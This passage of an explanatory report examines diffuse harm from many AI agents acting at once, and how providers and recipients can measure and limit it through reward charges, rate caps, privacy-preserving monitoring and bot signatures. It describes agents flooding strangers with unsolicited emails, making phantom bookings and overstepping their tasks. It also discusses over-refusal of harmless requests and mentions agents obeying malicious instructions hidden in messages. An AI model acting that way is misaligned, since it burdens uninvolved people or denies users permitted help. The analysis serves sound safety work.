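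The exercise could still catch a harm spread across many people if Claude added up the effects. If 1,000 agents each email 50 professors, and each email takes about 10 seconds to deal with, the professors lose about 139 hours. If each agent emails three, they lose about 8 hours. Anthropic already reasons this way about opinions, warning that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

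OpenAI's equivalent document is the *Model Spec*. Its October 2025 version gives sending an email as an example of an action that can be hard or impossible to reverse, and calls for extra care with such actions. OpenAI adds in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that an agent should fill in the missing details of a request while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". The number of professors to email is one of those details. But the Model Spec sorts risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, and the festival email doesn't clearly belong to any of them, because the agent understood a harmless request and carried it out without a mistake.

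People seem to use a version of the 1,000-user exercise without being told to. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked adults about someone who wants to use a more efficient fishing hook on a shared lake. The lake can support a few such hooks but not many. Participants found using the hook less acceptable when many others also wanted one, even though a single hook had the same effect in both cases. Children's judgements followed a similar pattern.

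Participants in these experiments considered only the people who wanted the hook, which avoids the usual problem with asking "what if everyone did that?". An agent would likewise need to estimate how many other users want the same thing at about the same time. A thousand calls to a clinic do little harm if they are spread over a year, but would overwhelm it if they all came within a minute.

Even with a good estimate, giving everyone the same answer may be a bad policy. If 20 people want to use the hook and the lake can support only five, allowing all 20 ruins the lake, and refusing them all turns away five people it could have supported. A lottery would be better, but copies of a model can't run one just by trying to choose randomly. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, asked 40 copies of one Claude model for a number from 1 to 100, and all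 40 chose 37. When told to pick a number that few others would, 18 chose 60, because they had all used the same session identifier as a source of randomness. Copies that each had a private token, or could run a command on a computer, matched each other about as rarely as dice would. The experiment comes from a little-known website and tested number choices rather than errands, but it is another reason to leave the random choice to ordinary software.

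Training on written principles affects behaviour. Anthropic's web page for *Claude's Constitution* says that the text "directly shapes Claude's behavior", though Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic also reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training on documents about the constitution, and on stories about admirable AIs, improved results on alignment tests that were very different from the training material. Teaching the reasons for good behaviour could work better than demonstrations alone, and combining the two worked best. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because an agent could do well on alignment tests and still send too many polite emails.

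A principle can cover absent victims and delayed harms, as can the rule against sending more than three emails. It also doesn't require anyone to find a tiny shift in millions of ratings. But the volume gap remains unless the agent has a realistic total to reason about.

### A charge inside the reward

A company could instead estimate the harm of each act and subtract that estimate from the agent's reward. This resembles a tax on pollution, except that nobody pays money and the penalty only changes which behaviour the agent learns.

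Suppose that agents make N calls to restaurants on a Friday evening, and that these calls delay people who are phoning for themselves by a total of H(N) = cN² seconds. The average harm per call is cN. The harm of one more call is

H(N + 1) − H(N) = c(N + 1)² − cN² = c(2N + 1) ≈ 2cN

The new call causes about as much delay as the average call, cN. It also adds to the congestion, which makes each of the N existing calls slightly more harmful and adds another cN in total. The right penalty is therefore about 2cN, or twice the average harm.

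Now let c be 0.001, and suppose 100,000 users each want a call worth 60 seconds of other people's time. The last column of the table gives the value of the calls minus the delay they cause.

| Calls made | Total delay | Average delay per call | Delay from one more call | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 139 hours |
| 30,000 | 250 hours | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 250 hours |
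| 60,000 | 1,000 hours | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 0 |
| 100,000 | 2,778 hours | 100 seconds | 200 seconds | −1,111 hours |

The best outcome is 30,000 calls, where one more call does as much harm as good. A charge of 2cN per call, which rises with volume, would stop the calls there. If the company charged the average harm instead, agents would keep calling until they reached 60,000 calls and the total harm cancelled the whole benefit, as on Hardin's pasture.

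A fixed charge can do worse. If the company measured the harm when agents made 10,000 calls, it would set the charge at 20 seconds. At ten times that volume the right charge is 200 seconds, but the agents would still weigh a 60-second benefit against a 20-second charge, and all 100,000 would phone. Conversely, a charge set at 200 seconds on a busy evening would prevent all 10,000 calls on a quiet one and lose 139 hours of net benefit.

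One way round this is to put the current charge in the agent's instructions and vary it during training. The agent could then learn to phone when the charge is low and to wait or use a booking form when it is high. The company could update the figure without retraining the agent, though for a server near its limit, the figure would have to change very quickly.

The company must also decide how many points of reward a second of a stranger's time is worth. Measuring phone queues can't settle this, although raters could help by choosing between outcomes with stated delays to other people. Once the company has chosen a rate, the penalty counts people who don't rate the agent, and training no longer depends on detecting their losses in noisy ratings. The penalty also assigns a size to any burden that two compared responses share, which comparing them can't reveal. Delayed harms, such as lost trust,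 remain hard to include because nobody knows their size.

The closest experiments concern a single agent. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) trained an agent in a simulated world with a penalty for disturbing its surroundings. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. But the penalty didn't depend on what other agents were doing, so the result doesn't show that a penalty can limit the total harm from many agents.

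Agents may also learn to do whatever the company forgot to penalize. When Sage banned unsolicited email, some of its agents were already preparing unrequested contributions to strangers' software projects. A penalty that covered only email could also leave agents free to make such contributions.

### Scoring the difference an agent makes

Research on multi-agent learning, in which several AI systems learn in a shared environment, offers a charge that adjusts itself. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer set out the idea in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). Let G be a measure of how well things go for everyone, z be what all the agents do, and z₋ᵢ be the same situation with agent i's action removed. Agent i's difference reward is

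Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's behaviour that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. One version of the measure is called "wonderful life utility", after the 1946 film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

In the restaurant example, G is the net benefit, 60N − 0.001N². At 10,000 calls, removing one loses 60 seconds of benefit and saves about 20 seconds of delay, so the difference reward is about 40. At 100,000 calls, the reward is about 60 − 200, or −140. The agent gets the right signal at both volumes without anyone setting a charge.

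Rewarding every agent with G itself would be simpler, but the agents would learn very slowly. At 10,000 calls, G is 500,000 seconds, and one agent's call accounts for only 40 of them. Whether 100 other agents happen to phone that evening changes G by about 4,000 seconds, a hundred times as much. The difference reward removes most of this noise.

Tumer and Agogino tested the method in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (2007), using a NASA flight simulator. Each agent controlled the spacing of aircraft passing through one point. Agents with individual rewards of this kind reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with agents that shared one overall reward. This was possible because the simulator could estimate the congestion that would have followed if one agent had acted differently.

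For most errands, no such simulator exists. G(z₋ᵢ) is the value of an outcome that never happened, so a company has to calculate it from a model of the whole system. A phone queue is fairly easy to model, because removing a three-minute call saves three minutes for everyone behind it. A restaurant table is harder, because somebody else might have booked it if the agent hadn't. In that case, the difference reward is the user's benefit minus that unknown diner's. For an unwanted email, the company would need to know whether the professor would otherwise have read another stranger's message three months later.

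The formula also holds everyone else's actions fixed, although people and other agents may respond. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why those responses are hard to predict. Widespread use of a new agent creates situations with no precedent. People may change their behaviour because they know that a system is predicting it. And there are soon too many possible combinations to calculate.

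Thresholds cause another problem. When a server is far over its limit, removing one request doesn't save it, so no agent's difference reward includes a penalty for the crash, but when it is over by a single request, every agent's reward includes the full penalty. Averaging the reward over many simulated evenings with different amounts of traffic would help, as would removing all of one provider's requests at once.

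A difference reward can therefore close the volume gap if a good model of the system exists and G includes the people who don't give ratings. The reward can include delayed harm only if the model runs far enough into the future.

### Training among other agents

Trivedi and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, use "solipsistic" for AI that learns as if the rest of the world were a fixed background. They say this approach assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the agent, that conditions after release match those in training, and that other agents are things to predict rather than participants who will adapt. They imagine a Friday in 2027 when competing booking systems, each doing what its developers trained it to do, make phantom reservations in San Francisco. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal even though some tables are empty.

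The scenario is fictional, but restaurants have already changed their rules because of bots. An agent that learned to book on last year's website may therefore do badly on this year's, partly because of what earlier agents did. Trivedi and colleagues call this behaviour self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change it.

Their remedy begins with testing. In an ordinary test, a company scores an agent on a fixed set of situations, D. In what they call a dynamic evaluation, the other participants change their behaviour in response to the agent's policy, π, so the situations depend on that policy and are written D_π. A booking test might include several hundred agents, simulated diners who phone for themselves, and restaurants that can raise their cancellation fees. The company would then look at how many people got a meal and how long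 they waited, as well as whether the agent booked a table.

A small test can reproduce the crowding that 10 million agents cause. In the earlier example, 10 million agents shared 270,000 phone lines, or about 37 agents per line. A test with 1,000 agents and 27 lines has the same ratio. Making the simulated people realistic is harder. Trivedi and colleagues also want participants that adapt strategically and scores that researchers can compare across tests, and they conclude that no existing method meets all their requirements.

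Their paper makes an argument but doesn't measure whether population training works. Smaller experiments support testing agents in groups. For instance, the two-road experiment revealed a traffic jam that no test of one driver could have shown.

Training in a group doesn't by itself make agents considerate. If each agent earns its reward only by getting its own user a table, practice against 200 rivals may teach it to check more often and hold more reservations. The company would have to add a charge or a difference reward to change what the agents are competing for. Even a collective reward may not be stable, since contributions collapsed during Avalon-M1-Mini's training. Population training is therefore most useful for exposing the agent to the effects of volume and to some delayed responses, while the reward still determines whose losses the agent takes into account.

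### Too much caution

An agent that thinks about totals may refuse requests that do almost no harm. It might decline to phone a clinic for a sick user because the line would jam if thousands of others called, even though it isn't busy now. Anthropic tells Claude that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and warns it against citing unlikely harms or checking in more than a simple task requires. These warnings are reasonable, but they make Claude less likely to hold back when a small harm really is adding up.

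Over-refusal is especially likely when agents have to guess the total. In the restaurant example, an agent that sees only one user's request can't tell whether 10,000 or 100,000 others are phoning that evening, and the right charge differs tenfold between the two. If all copies make the same wrong guess, their errors don't cancel out, so they may all phone or all hold back when the line is free.

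The provider is in a better position to know. Anthropic says it can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and gives this as a reason for Claude to follow its more specific guidelines. A guideline could tell agents to contact one professor at a time, or not to phone clinics in the first half-hour of the day. Each agent would then have to guess much less, though a provider sees only its own agents' activity.

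### Loyalty to the user

A person who asks an agent to book a restaurant table expects it to act for them. If it quietly gives up the table because another diner might enjoy the meal more, the user has good reason to feel betrayed. This objection is strongest against difference rewards, which can make an agent weigh its user's benefit against everyone else's. A penalty for taking up a stranger's time is easier to defend, because the agent still pursues the user's goal but takes other people's time into account, as a considerate human assistant would.

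Anthropic makes a similar distinction for negotiations, where Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. It also wants Claude to say which parts of a task it isn't doing. An agent that stops after three professors should therefore tell the organiser, who can then decide whether to write to the other 47 personally. Some will, but most will probably write to fewer because the letters take effort.

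### Losing users to less restrained rivals

A provider that trains its agents to hold back may also lose users. Suppose two providers each serve half of the 100,000 people who want a restaurant call, and one trains its agents to make only 15,000 calls. The total falls from 100,000 to 65,000, and the delay to other people falls from 2,778 hours to about 1,174. That saves them about 1,600 hours, far more than the calls were worth to the users who gave them up (about 580 hours), but only the restrained provider's users lose out. If the 35,000 who got no call all switch to the rival, the total returns to 100,000 and the restrained provider has lost 70% of its users.

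OpenAI expects competition to discourage developers who build products on its models from imposing overly restrictive rules on users, because those who do "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition also discourages restrictions that protect people other than the user, because those people don't choose the product.

Trivedi and colleagues question the more optimistic view that users and regulators will abandon agents that behave badly. They argue that competition produces cooperation only under certain conditions, such as when parties who can recognise each other deal repeatedly, and when they can build a reputation or punish bad behaviour. A professor who gets one email from an unfamiliar agent may not know which company's model wrote it, and so can't reward the provider whose agents write less often. Agents' restraint would be easier to sustain if websites and restaurants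 could identify considerate agents and give them better access.

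## What can providers monitor and limit across all their agents?

A provider with records of what its agents do can count how many are writing to the same professor, which a single agent can't do. The records it has depend on whether it supplies the model, runs the platform or does both.

### What each party can see

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that another company builds on OpenAI's model. OpenAI, the app company, the customer and anyone the assistant contacts each have only part of the record.

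| Party | What it can usually see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The text and each request to use a tool | Whether the action took place, and which requests belong to one task |
| Agent platform | Recipients, web addresses, phone numbers and times | What agents on other platforms are doing |
| User with their own software | Everything their own agents do | What everyone else's agents are doing |
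| Recipient | The messages and calls that arrive | How many other people got them |

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 998,481 requests to use tools, made by agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had to judge each request alone because it can't reliably link requests into sessions. It also can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders goes through. But it can follow a session from start to finish in Claude Code, its own coding product.

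About 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which is about 8,000 in every million. Claude also scored the risk of each action from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7. That seems fair for one reminder, but diffuse harm can arise even when nothing goes wrong, so averaging these scores wouldn't reveal it.

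A supplier could still notice that agents on ten unconnected platforms are all emailing the same professor, because the address usually appears in an agent's request to its email tool. It would miss this if a platform's software gave the model only a label such as "contact 17" and filled in the address afterwards. The platform itself knows the address because it has to deliver the email.

If a user runs both an open model and mail software on a private machine, no model provider has the text and no email platform has the address. The recipient can't judge the scale of the sending either, since, as Kgomo points out, that takes delivery records for a defined period.

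### Counting across accounts

Suppose 60 users of one platform ask their agents to ring the same restaurant at five o'clock on a Friday. The platform could handle the calls in five steps:

1. It records the type of action, the destination and the time of each request. It doesn't need the user's name or the words of the call.
2. It replaces the phone number with a code, using a formula that combines the number with a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so the platform can still count calls to it.
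3. It adds up the requests for that code across all accounts and gets 60.
4. It compares the total with what the restaurant can handle, say 20 automated calls an hour, and with anything the restaurant has asked for, such as no automated calls during dinner.
5. It delays some calls, merges them, refuses them or alerts a member of staff.

The secret key matters because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers. Without the key, anyone with a copy of the records could run every number through the formula and match the results to the recorded codes.

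The platform can merge calls when users want the same information. If 30 of the 60 users only want to know whether the restaurant has a vegan menu, one call can get the answer for all 30. If a restaurant has asked for no automated calls, the platform can refuse to make them and tell users to phone the restaurant themselves. An alert makes sense when a total jumps for no obvious reason.

The platform also has to count each call before it happens. If it updates the total only when a call ends, 60 agents that check at the same moment will all see a total of zero, and all of them will call. The platform must therefore check the total and reserve a slot in a single step, then release the slot if the call fails.

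Few restaurants publish how many automated calls they can take. A platform could estimate this from how long its agents spend on hold, and could estimate a website's capacity from its response times. There is no such signal for a professor's inbox, so for email the platform has to rely on a general rule or on what the professor has asked for.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Providers can count only the actions they have thought to count. To discover new patterns, a provider has to look through its agents' activity, which users may not want employees to read. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built for this purpose. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The tool groups similar descriptions, removes small groups and summarises the rest, and another model checks the summaries for private information.

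Anthropic's tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, helped the company detect coordinated misuse that no single conversation revealed. The published results left out business customers and developers who build on Anthropic's models, and these groups run many agents. The 2026 study of tool requests did cover those developers.

Later systems offer stronger guarantees. *Urania* (2025) describes Clio's protections as heuristic, meaning that they rest on sensible precautions and not on a mathematical proof. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that private details can still leak from Clio's summaries. Urania instead uses differential privacy, which restricts how much any one person's data can change the published results. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the program that produces the results. For every set of possible results S,

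P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Google has since applied Urania to requests for its image generator Nano Banana (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). *SHIP* (2026) describes another system with the same kind of guarantee.

A program can meet this condition for a simple count by adding random noise. If each user adds at most one to the count and ε is 1, the usual noise has less than a 1% chance of changing the result by more than 5. A platform could therefore publish that its agents made about 200 calls to a clinic without revealing whether any particular user's agent had called.

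Differential privacy is harder to provide with agents because one user's agent may act many times. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that a user with several conversations can affect several published figures, so the system has to limit each user's contribution. If a user can add 50 to a count instead of 1, the noise must be 50 times as large. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes tracking the total privacy loss from an agent's many queries in a session as an open problem.

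These tools are better for studying trends than for protecting one recipient. Clio removes names, and *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size for a group. The roughly 40 emails Jeff Sebo got from iLands agents would fall below that minimum, or disappear into a larger group about writing to researchers. Noise also makes small counts unreliable. To enforce a limit of one email per person per week, a platform must know whether the count is zero or one, and at ε = 1 it would guess wrong about 30% of the time. It needs exact, coded counts to enforce limits and can use noisy ones for publication.

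### Spreading actions over time

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token-bucket algorithm. (These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with iLands's currency.) The bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens per hour until it is full. Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the next action has to wait or fail. If t hours have passed since the last check, the new number of tokens is

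min(b, old number + r × t)

In any period of t hours, the bucket allows at most b + r × t actions.

Suppose b is 3 and r is 20 for the Friday calls. Three agents call at five o'clock and another calls every three minutes after that, so 23 have called by six. If 20 people an hour also call for themselves, the line gets about 40 calls an hour. With calls lasting a minute on average, the queue formula used earlier shows that callers spend about 3 minutes each on the phone. Without the bucket, the line would get 80 calls in an hour, and it can handle only 60.

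The sixtieth agent would not get its token until 7:51, which is probably too late for dinner. The platform should tell the agent's user at five o'clock, so they can book online or choose another restaurant.

A daily cap doesn't prevent bursts. An agent with a cap of 200 emails a day can send them all in a minute, and if the cap resets at midnight, it can send 200 just before midnight and another 200 just after. Nylas, which sells email accounts for agents, advises developers to add an hourly cap for this reason. A bucket with b = 10 and r = 8.3 per hour would allow about 200 emails a day but no more than 18 in any hour.

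### Caps on agents, accounts and recipients

If iLands had limited each of its 27,000 agents to five emails a day, they could still have sent 135,000 a day in total, and Sebo could still have received 40 in a week, one from each of 40 agents. A platform-wide cap of one email per recipient per week would have stopped 39 of those 40.

| Unit of the cap | Example | What the cap still allows |
|---|---|---|
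| Agent | Five emails a day | 135,000 emails a day from 27,000 agents |
| User account | 20 emails a day | 40 users' agents all writing to one person |
| Whole platform | 27,000 emails a week | 40 emails each to 675 people |
| Recipient | One email a week from the platform | One email each to a million people |

A cap per recipient keeps agents from flooding any one person with emails, but it doesn't limit the total number sent. If 27,000 agents each sent 35 emails a week and no two emails went to the same person, 945,000 people a week would get one email each. At ten seconds per email, they would spend a total of 2,625 hours a week reading them. A platform that wants to limit both needs a cap on the total as well as a cap per recipient.

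A cap on each agent is also easy to get round by accident, because a person with ten agents gets ten times the allowance. AgentMail, a company that gives agents their own inboxes, allowed one agent per person when it launched its sign-up service in May 2026, but planned to allow several because many people already run agents in parallel.

A cap per recipient forces the platform to choose which email gets through. If it delivers the earliest one, agents have a reason to write as soon as the week begins, and the professor may get a dull sales pitch while an interesting invitation is held back. A weekly digest of one-line summaries would avoid this. If each summary takes three seconds to read, 40 offers take two minutes, compared with 40 minutes if each full email takes a minute to consider.

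The platform also has to decide what counts as one recipient. If the cap is one email a week per address, a professor with three addresses can get three emails a week, while a newsroom whose 50 reporters share an address can get only one.

### What providers say they do

Nylas limits how many messages an AI agent can send to protect other people from the agent, unlike a limit on requests, which protects a company from its users (Muhammad, *Designing Send Limits for AI Agents*). It caps each agent account at 200 messages a day, mainly to contain faults such as an agent that keeps resending the same email or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a message.

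Nylas also limits bandwidth and an organisation's monthly sending, according to its *Agent Account usage limits*. These limits count what customers send rather than what any one person receives, so fifty accounts on different customers' systems could each email the same professor without coming near a limit. AgentMail has a stricter rule for new agents. Until a person confirms that an agent is theirs, it can email only that person, and at most ten times a day.

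Google's new rules are broader but have a different purpose. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reports that from 1 February 2027, AI agents must use Google's own servers to reach Gmail, Calendar and its other office products. The terms also forbid disguising an agent to avoid the rule. Google will start charging for the heaviest use on 1 April, according to *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027* (Touil, 2026). Google says its usage tiers guard against abuse of its systems and accidental large-scale removal of data, and it expects fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard tier.

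Google's rules could still reduce unsolicited email from agents. On the public version of the Gmail server, an agent can draft an email but the user has to click Send, which restores a little of the effort that used to limit such email. But Google lets approved partners offer sending, and Anthropic's connector for Claude already does. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that developers and business customers have objected because the rules could make agents harder to build.

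Gmail's rules for senders protect recipients more directly. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require senders to keep the share of their messages that people report as spam below 0.3%, and set extra conditions for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. *Mailgun Adds Alerts at Google's 0.3% Spam Rate Limit* (Touil, 2026) reports that the email company Mailgun began warning customers in December 2026 when their spam rate reaches 0.3%.

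A percentage can hide a large number of emails sent to one person, though. Suppose a platform sends 27,000 emails to Gmail users in a week and one person reports all 40 that they got. The complaint rate is 0.15%, half the limit. If instead 675 people got 40 emails each and reported just one, the rate would be 2.5%, far above the limit. The rule therefore works when many people complain, but not when they delete the messages instead.

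In 2008, Facebook announced that the number of emails an app could send each user per day would depend mainly on how often people switched that app's emails off (Whitnah, 2008, *User Feedback-based Allocations for Email*). An agent platform could adjust its caps in the same way. But Facebook counted each app separately, so a user with 40 apps could still get 40 emails.

| Limit | What it counts | Whom it mainly protects |
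|---|---|---|
| Google's usage tiers | Requests to Google's systems | Google and its users' data |
| Nylas's daily quota | Emails from each account | Strangers, if one agent goes wrong |
| AgentMail's rule for new agents | Emails from agents nobody has claimed | Strangers |
| Google's 0.3% rule | Spam reports about each sender | Gmail users |
| Facebook's 2008 allowance | Emails from each app to each user | Facebook users |

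Some of these limits protect outsiders, but none counts everything one person gets from all of a platform's agents. The deduplication that iLands promised to consider would come closest.

Usage policies and published misuse reports help less, because they deal mainly with people who intend harm. When Anthropic Insights finds violations of Anthropic's policies, the company passes the combined data to its safety staff. But if a professor receives 40 polite emails from different users, none of those emails violates a policy.

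### Privacy, false alarms and useful bulk messages

A record of whom people's agents contact can be revealing, for example if it includes a divorce lawyer or an addiction clinic. Shavit and colleagues warn that even monitoring meant to help users could lead them to censor themselves, and that governments could use it to control people. A weekly cap needs little data, though, because the platform can store just a coded address and a count, delete both after seven days and then change the key.

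For agents that run on users' own devices, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which devices upload data that the provider can see only after software has combined and anonymised it. With such a system, a provider could count the agents calling clinics in a city without getting a list of callers.

False alarms are likely to outnumber real ones because overload is rare. Suppose a platform watches a million destinations and 100 of them are overloaded. If its alarm catches 95 of those and goes off wrongly for 0.1% of the others, there will be about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 12 will be real. A false alarm may come from a harmless surge, such as a rush of calls when concert tickets go on sale at a stadium with 50 people answering its phones.

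A ten-minute delay does little harm to the 1,000 wrongly flagged businesses, while a refusal could lose them customers. The platform could therefore begin with a delay and refuse calls only after someone has checked. Shavit and colleagues suggest automatic shutdowns for more serious signs of danger, such as a sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts, and compare these shutdowns to the rules that halt trading when share prices crash.

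Some bulk contact is also useful. A school may need to tell 2,000 parents that it is closing, and a cap on its account would delay the message. Parents have agreed to hear from the school, so the platform could exempt messages that people have asked for, as well as replies.

Unsolicited messages are harder to handle when they ought to arrive in large numbers. If a hospital is about to close, 10,000 residents may ask their agents to email the same member of parliament. A cap of one email per recipient would let one through and block the other 9,999. Combining the emails into a digest would preserve the number of objections but might lose the personal stories that make them persuasive. Public offices probably need a limit based on how many emails their staff can read, with the rest waiting in a queue.

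### Several platforms and private machines

Jay's *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* reports that the iLands agent and an agent from another platform, Organ, emailed the founder of DB Pro on the same day. If each platform had allowed one email per recipient per week, both emails would still have arrived. Ten platforms with that limit could together send a person ten emails a week.

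Platforms can share a website's capacity without exchanging any data. Each one raises its request rate by a fixed amount every second while the site responds normally, and halves the rate when the site slows down. Suppose two platforms send 700 and 200 requests a second to a server that can handle 1,000. Each raises its rate by 10 every second until the site slows, then both halve their rates. The increases leave the gap between them at 500, but the first halving cuts it to 250 and the second to 125, so the rates even out. Internet software has shared connections in much this way since the late 1980s. The method depends on a quick sign of overload, so it can't protect an inbox.

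Agents running on private machines are even harder to monitor and limit. The agent mail software described in mails-agent's *Limits & Quotas* allows 100 emails a day per mailbox by default, but anyone who hosts it can change the number. The default won't stop a determined spammer, but well-meaning users may never change it, so developers can still reduce diffuse harm by setting it low. They could also limit emails per recipient, though this limit would cover only one user's agents.

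### Who has a reason to hold back?

Monitoring costs money, and Shavit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to monitor less so that they can charge lower prices. Having the same model review everything an agent writes may double the cost of running the agent. Counting is much cheaper because it doesn't require a model, so cost is a poor excuse for a platform not knowing how many emails its agents have sent to one person.

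Lost sales are a more serious obstacle. Nylas includes 10,000 emails a month and charges for any beyond that, so its revenue can rise as its customers send more. A platform that blocks 39 out of 40 emails to one person also disappoints 39 users, who may not care that the recipient prefers fewer emails.

Email platforms have one selfish reason for restraint. If enough people report a platform's messages as spam, Gmail may slow or block them, including those from its more considerate customers. The penalties for excessive phone calls and restaurant bookings are less well established, so a platform has less to lose by letting its agents crowd a booking line.

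### Shared lists and outside audits

Platforms could share a suppression list of people whom agents must not contact, so that a professor could opt out once instead of on every platform. In the nearest existing model, Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, publishes lists of suspect senders that other companies' mail systems can consult (Spamhaus, *Sender Guidelines*). This suggests that rival companies can rely on a common list, though a list of recipients raises different problems.

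A shared list of people who have opted out of unsolicited email would be valuable to spammers. Instead of sharing one, platforms could send a coded address to a central service, which would reply only "yes" or "no" to whether that address had been opted out. The service would limit how many addresses each platform could check. It would also need to confirm that each opt-out came from the owner of the address, or a business could stop agents from contacting a rival's sales office by opting it out.

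The same service could keep a shared count. If five platforms each allow one email per recipient per week, a professor can get five a week. With a shared count, each platform would first check whether another had used that week's allowance, so the professor would get at most one. This would help people who would rather get an occasional message than opt out altogether. A platform that refused to join could keep sending as before, so the benefit would depend on how many agents the member platforms run.

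Outside audits could show whether companies keep their promises. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations each. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, and could publish findings that Anthropic didn't like. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections. None of the groups set out to count how often agents contacted strangers, but the pilot is good evidence that a company can let outsiders study its data without showing them private conversations.

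It was also slow and expensive, and a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories that nobody could check against the originals. Auditing delivery records would be simpler. An auditor could ask for the largest number of unsolicited emails any one person got from the platform's agents in a week, a figure that needn't identify anyone. The auditor could also tell 40 test agents to email the same test address and count the messages that arrive.

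Auditing one company at a time would still miss harms that add up across companies. Three platforms could each truthfully report that nobody got more than ten emails a week from their agents, while one professor got ten from each. An auditor could detect this only by combining the three sets of records, which would require the platforms to identify each person by the same code.

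## How can people and sites on the receiving end protect themselves?

People and websites that receive agents' traffic can protect themselves without waiting for providers to limit it. They can ask agents to stay away, check whose agent is visiting, require payment or effort for access, or block agents entirely. Asking is free but works only if the agent cooperates, while the stronger measures also stop some human visitors.

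### Asking agents to stay away

A website owner can publish a text file called robots.txt, which bots are supposed to read before they open any other page. It lists bots by name and the parts of the site each one should avoid. Some owners also use it to ask for a crawl delay, a minimum number of seconds between page loads.

A robots.txt file can't limit total traffic. If the site owner asks for ten seconds between pages, a thousand agents that all comply can still load 100 pages a second. The file also couldn't originally distinguish between uses of a page. Cloudflare's newer Content-Signal line states separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026).

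*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes two other signals that suit agents better. Cache-Control specifies how long a program may reuse its copy of a page, and Retry-After specifies how long it should wait before trying again. An agent platform that followed Cache-Control could load a restaurant's menu once and use that copy for every user who asked about it that day.

All of these are only requests. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested how well bots obey them. A fully obedient bot that is banned from every page opens only robots.txt, so the researchers measured obedience to a complete ban by the share of each bot's requests that went to that file. Bots generally obeyed less as the rules became stricter, from a crawl delay to a complete ban. Crawlers that collect data for search engine optimisation obeyed most, closely followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers.

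But in November 2026, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* reported that the programs OpenAI and xAI use to fetch pages for users did not honour robots.txt. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because people start its visits. Anthropic says its bots respect the file even when a user prompted the visit, and xAI's documentation doesn't address the question. ChatGPT-User was the busiest AI bot on DataDome's network in early 2026, so OpenAI's policy affects website owners more than the compliance of many smaller bots does.

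OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a single visit, because nobody expects a person's browser to check robots.txt. However, a browser shows the page to a person, while the fetcher passes it to software that may then open ten more pages. The burden on the site depends on the total number of visits, regardless of who started them. robots.txt is therefore least reliable for the traffic that best fits the definition of a diffuse harm.

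### Checking whose agent it is

Any program can claim to be a well-known bot. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research that attributes some of AI bots' apparent disobedience to impostors. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would let website owners detect them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the September draft, which works as follows:

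1. The company that runs an agent creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes that web address. The signature covers the name of the site and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits.
4. The site's owner can then count, limit or block all requests signed under that address.

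The fourth step lets a site do some of the aggregate monitoring that otherwise only a provider can do. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and people use 700 at busy times. The owner could divide the remaining 300 by allowing three known agent companies 80 each and all other agents 60 between them. These limits would hold however many users each company had. But the owner couldn't tell whether a company's 80 requests came from one user or from 80, and the draft advises against keys that identify individual people.

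A valid signature doesn't prove who operates an agent, that the agent is harmless, or that it has permission to visit. Because an operator can abandon one address and start again with another, the owner in the example gives newcomers a shared allowance. Someone who copies a signature that covers only the site's name can reuse it on that site until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

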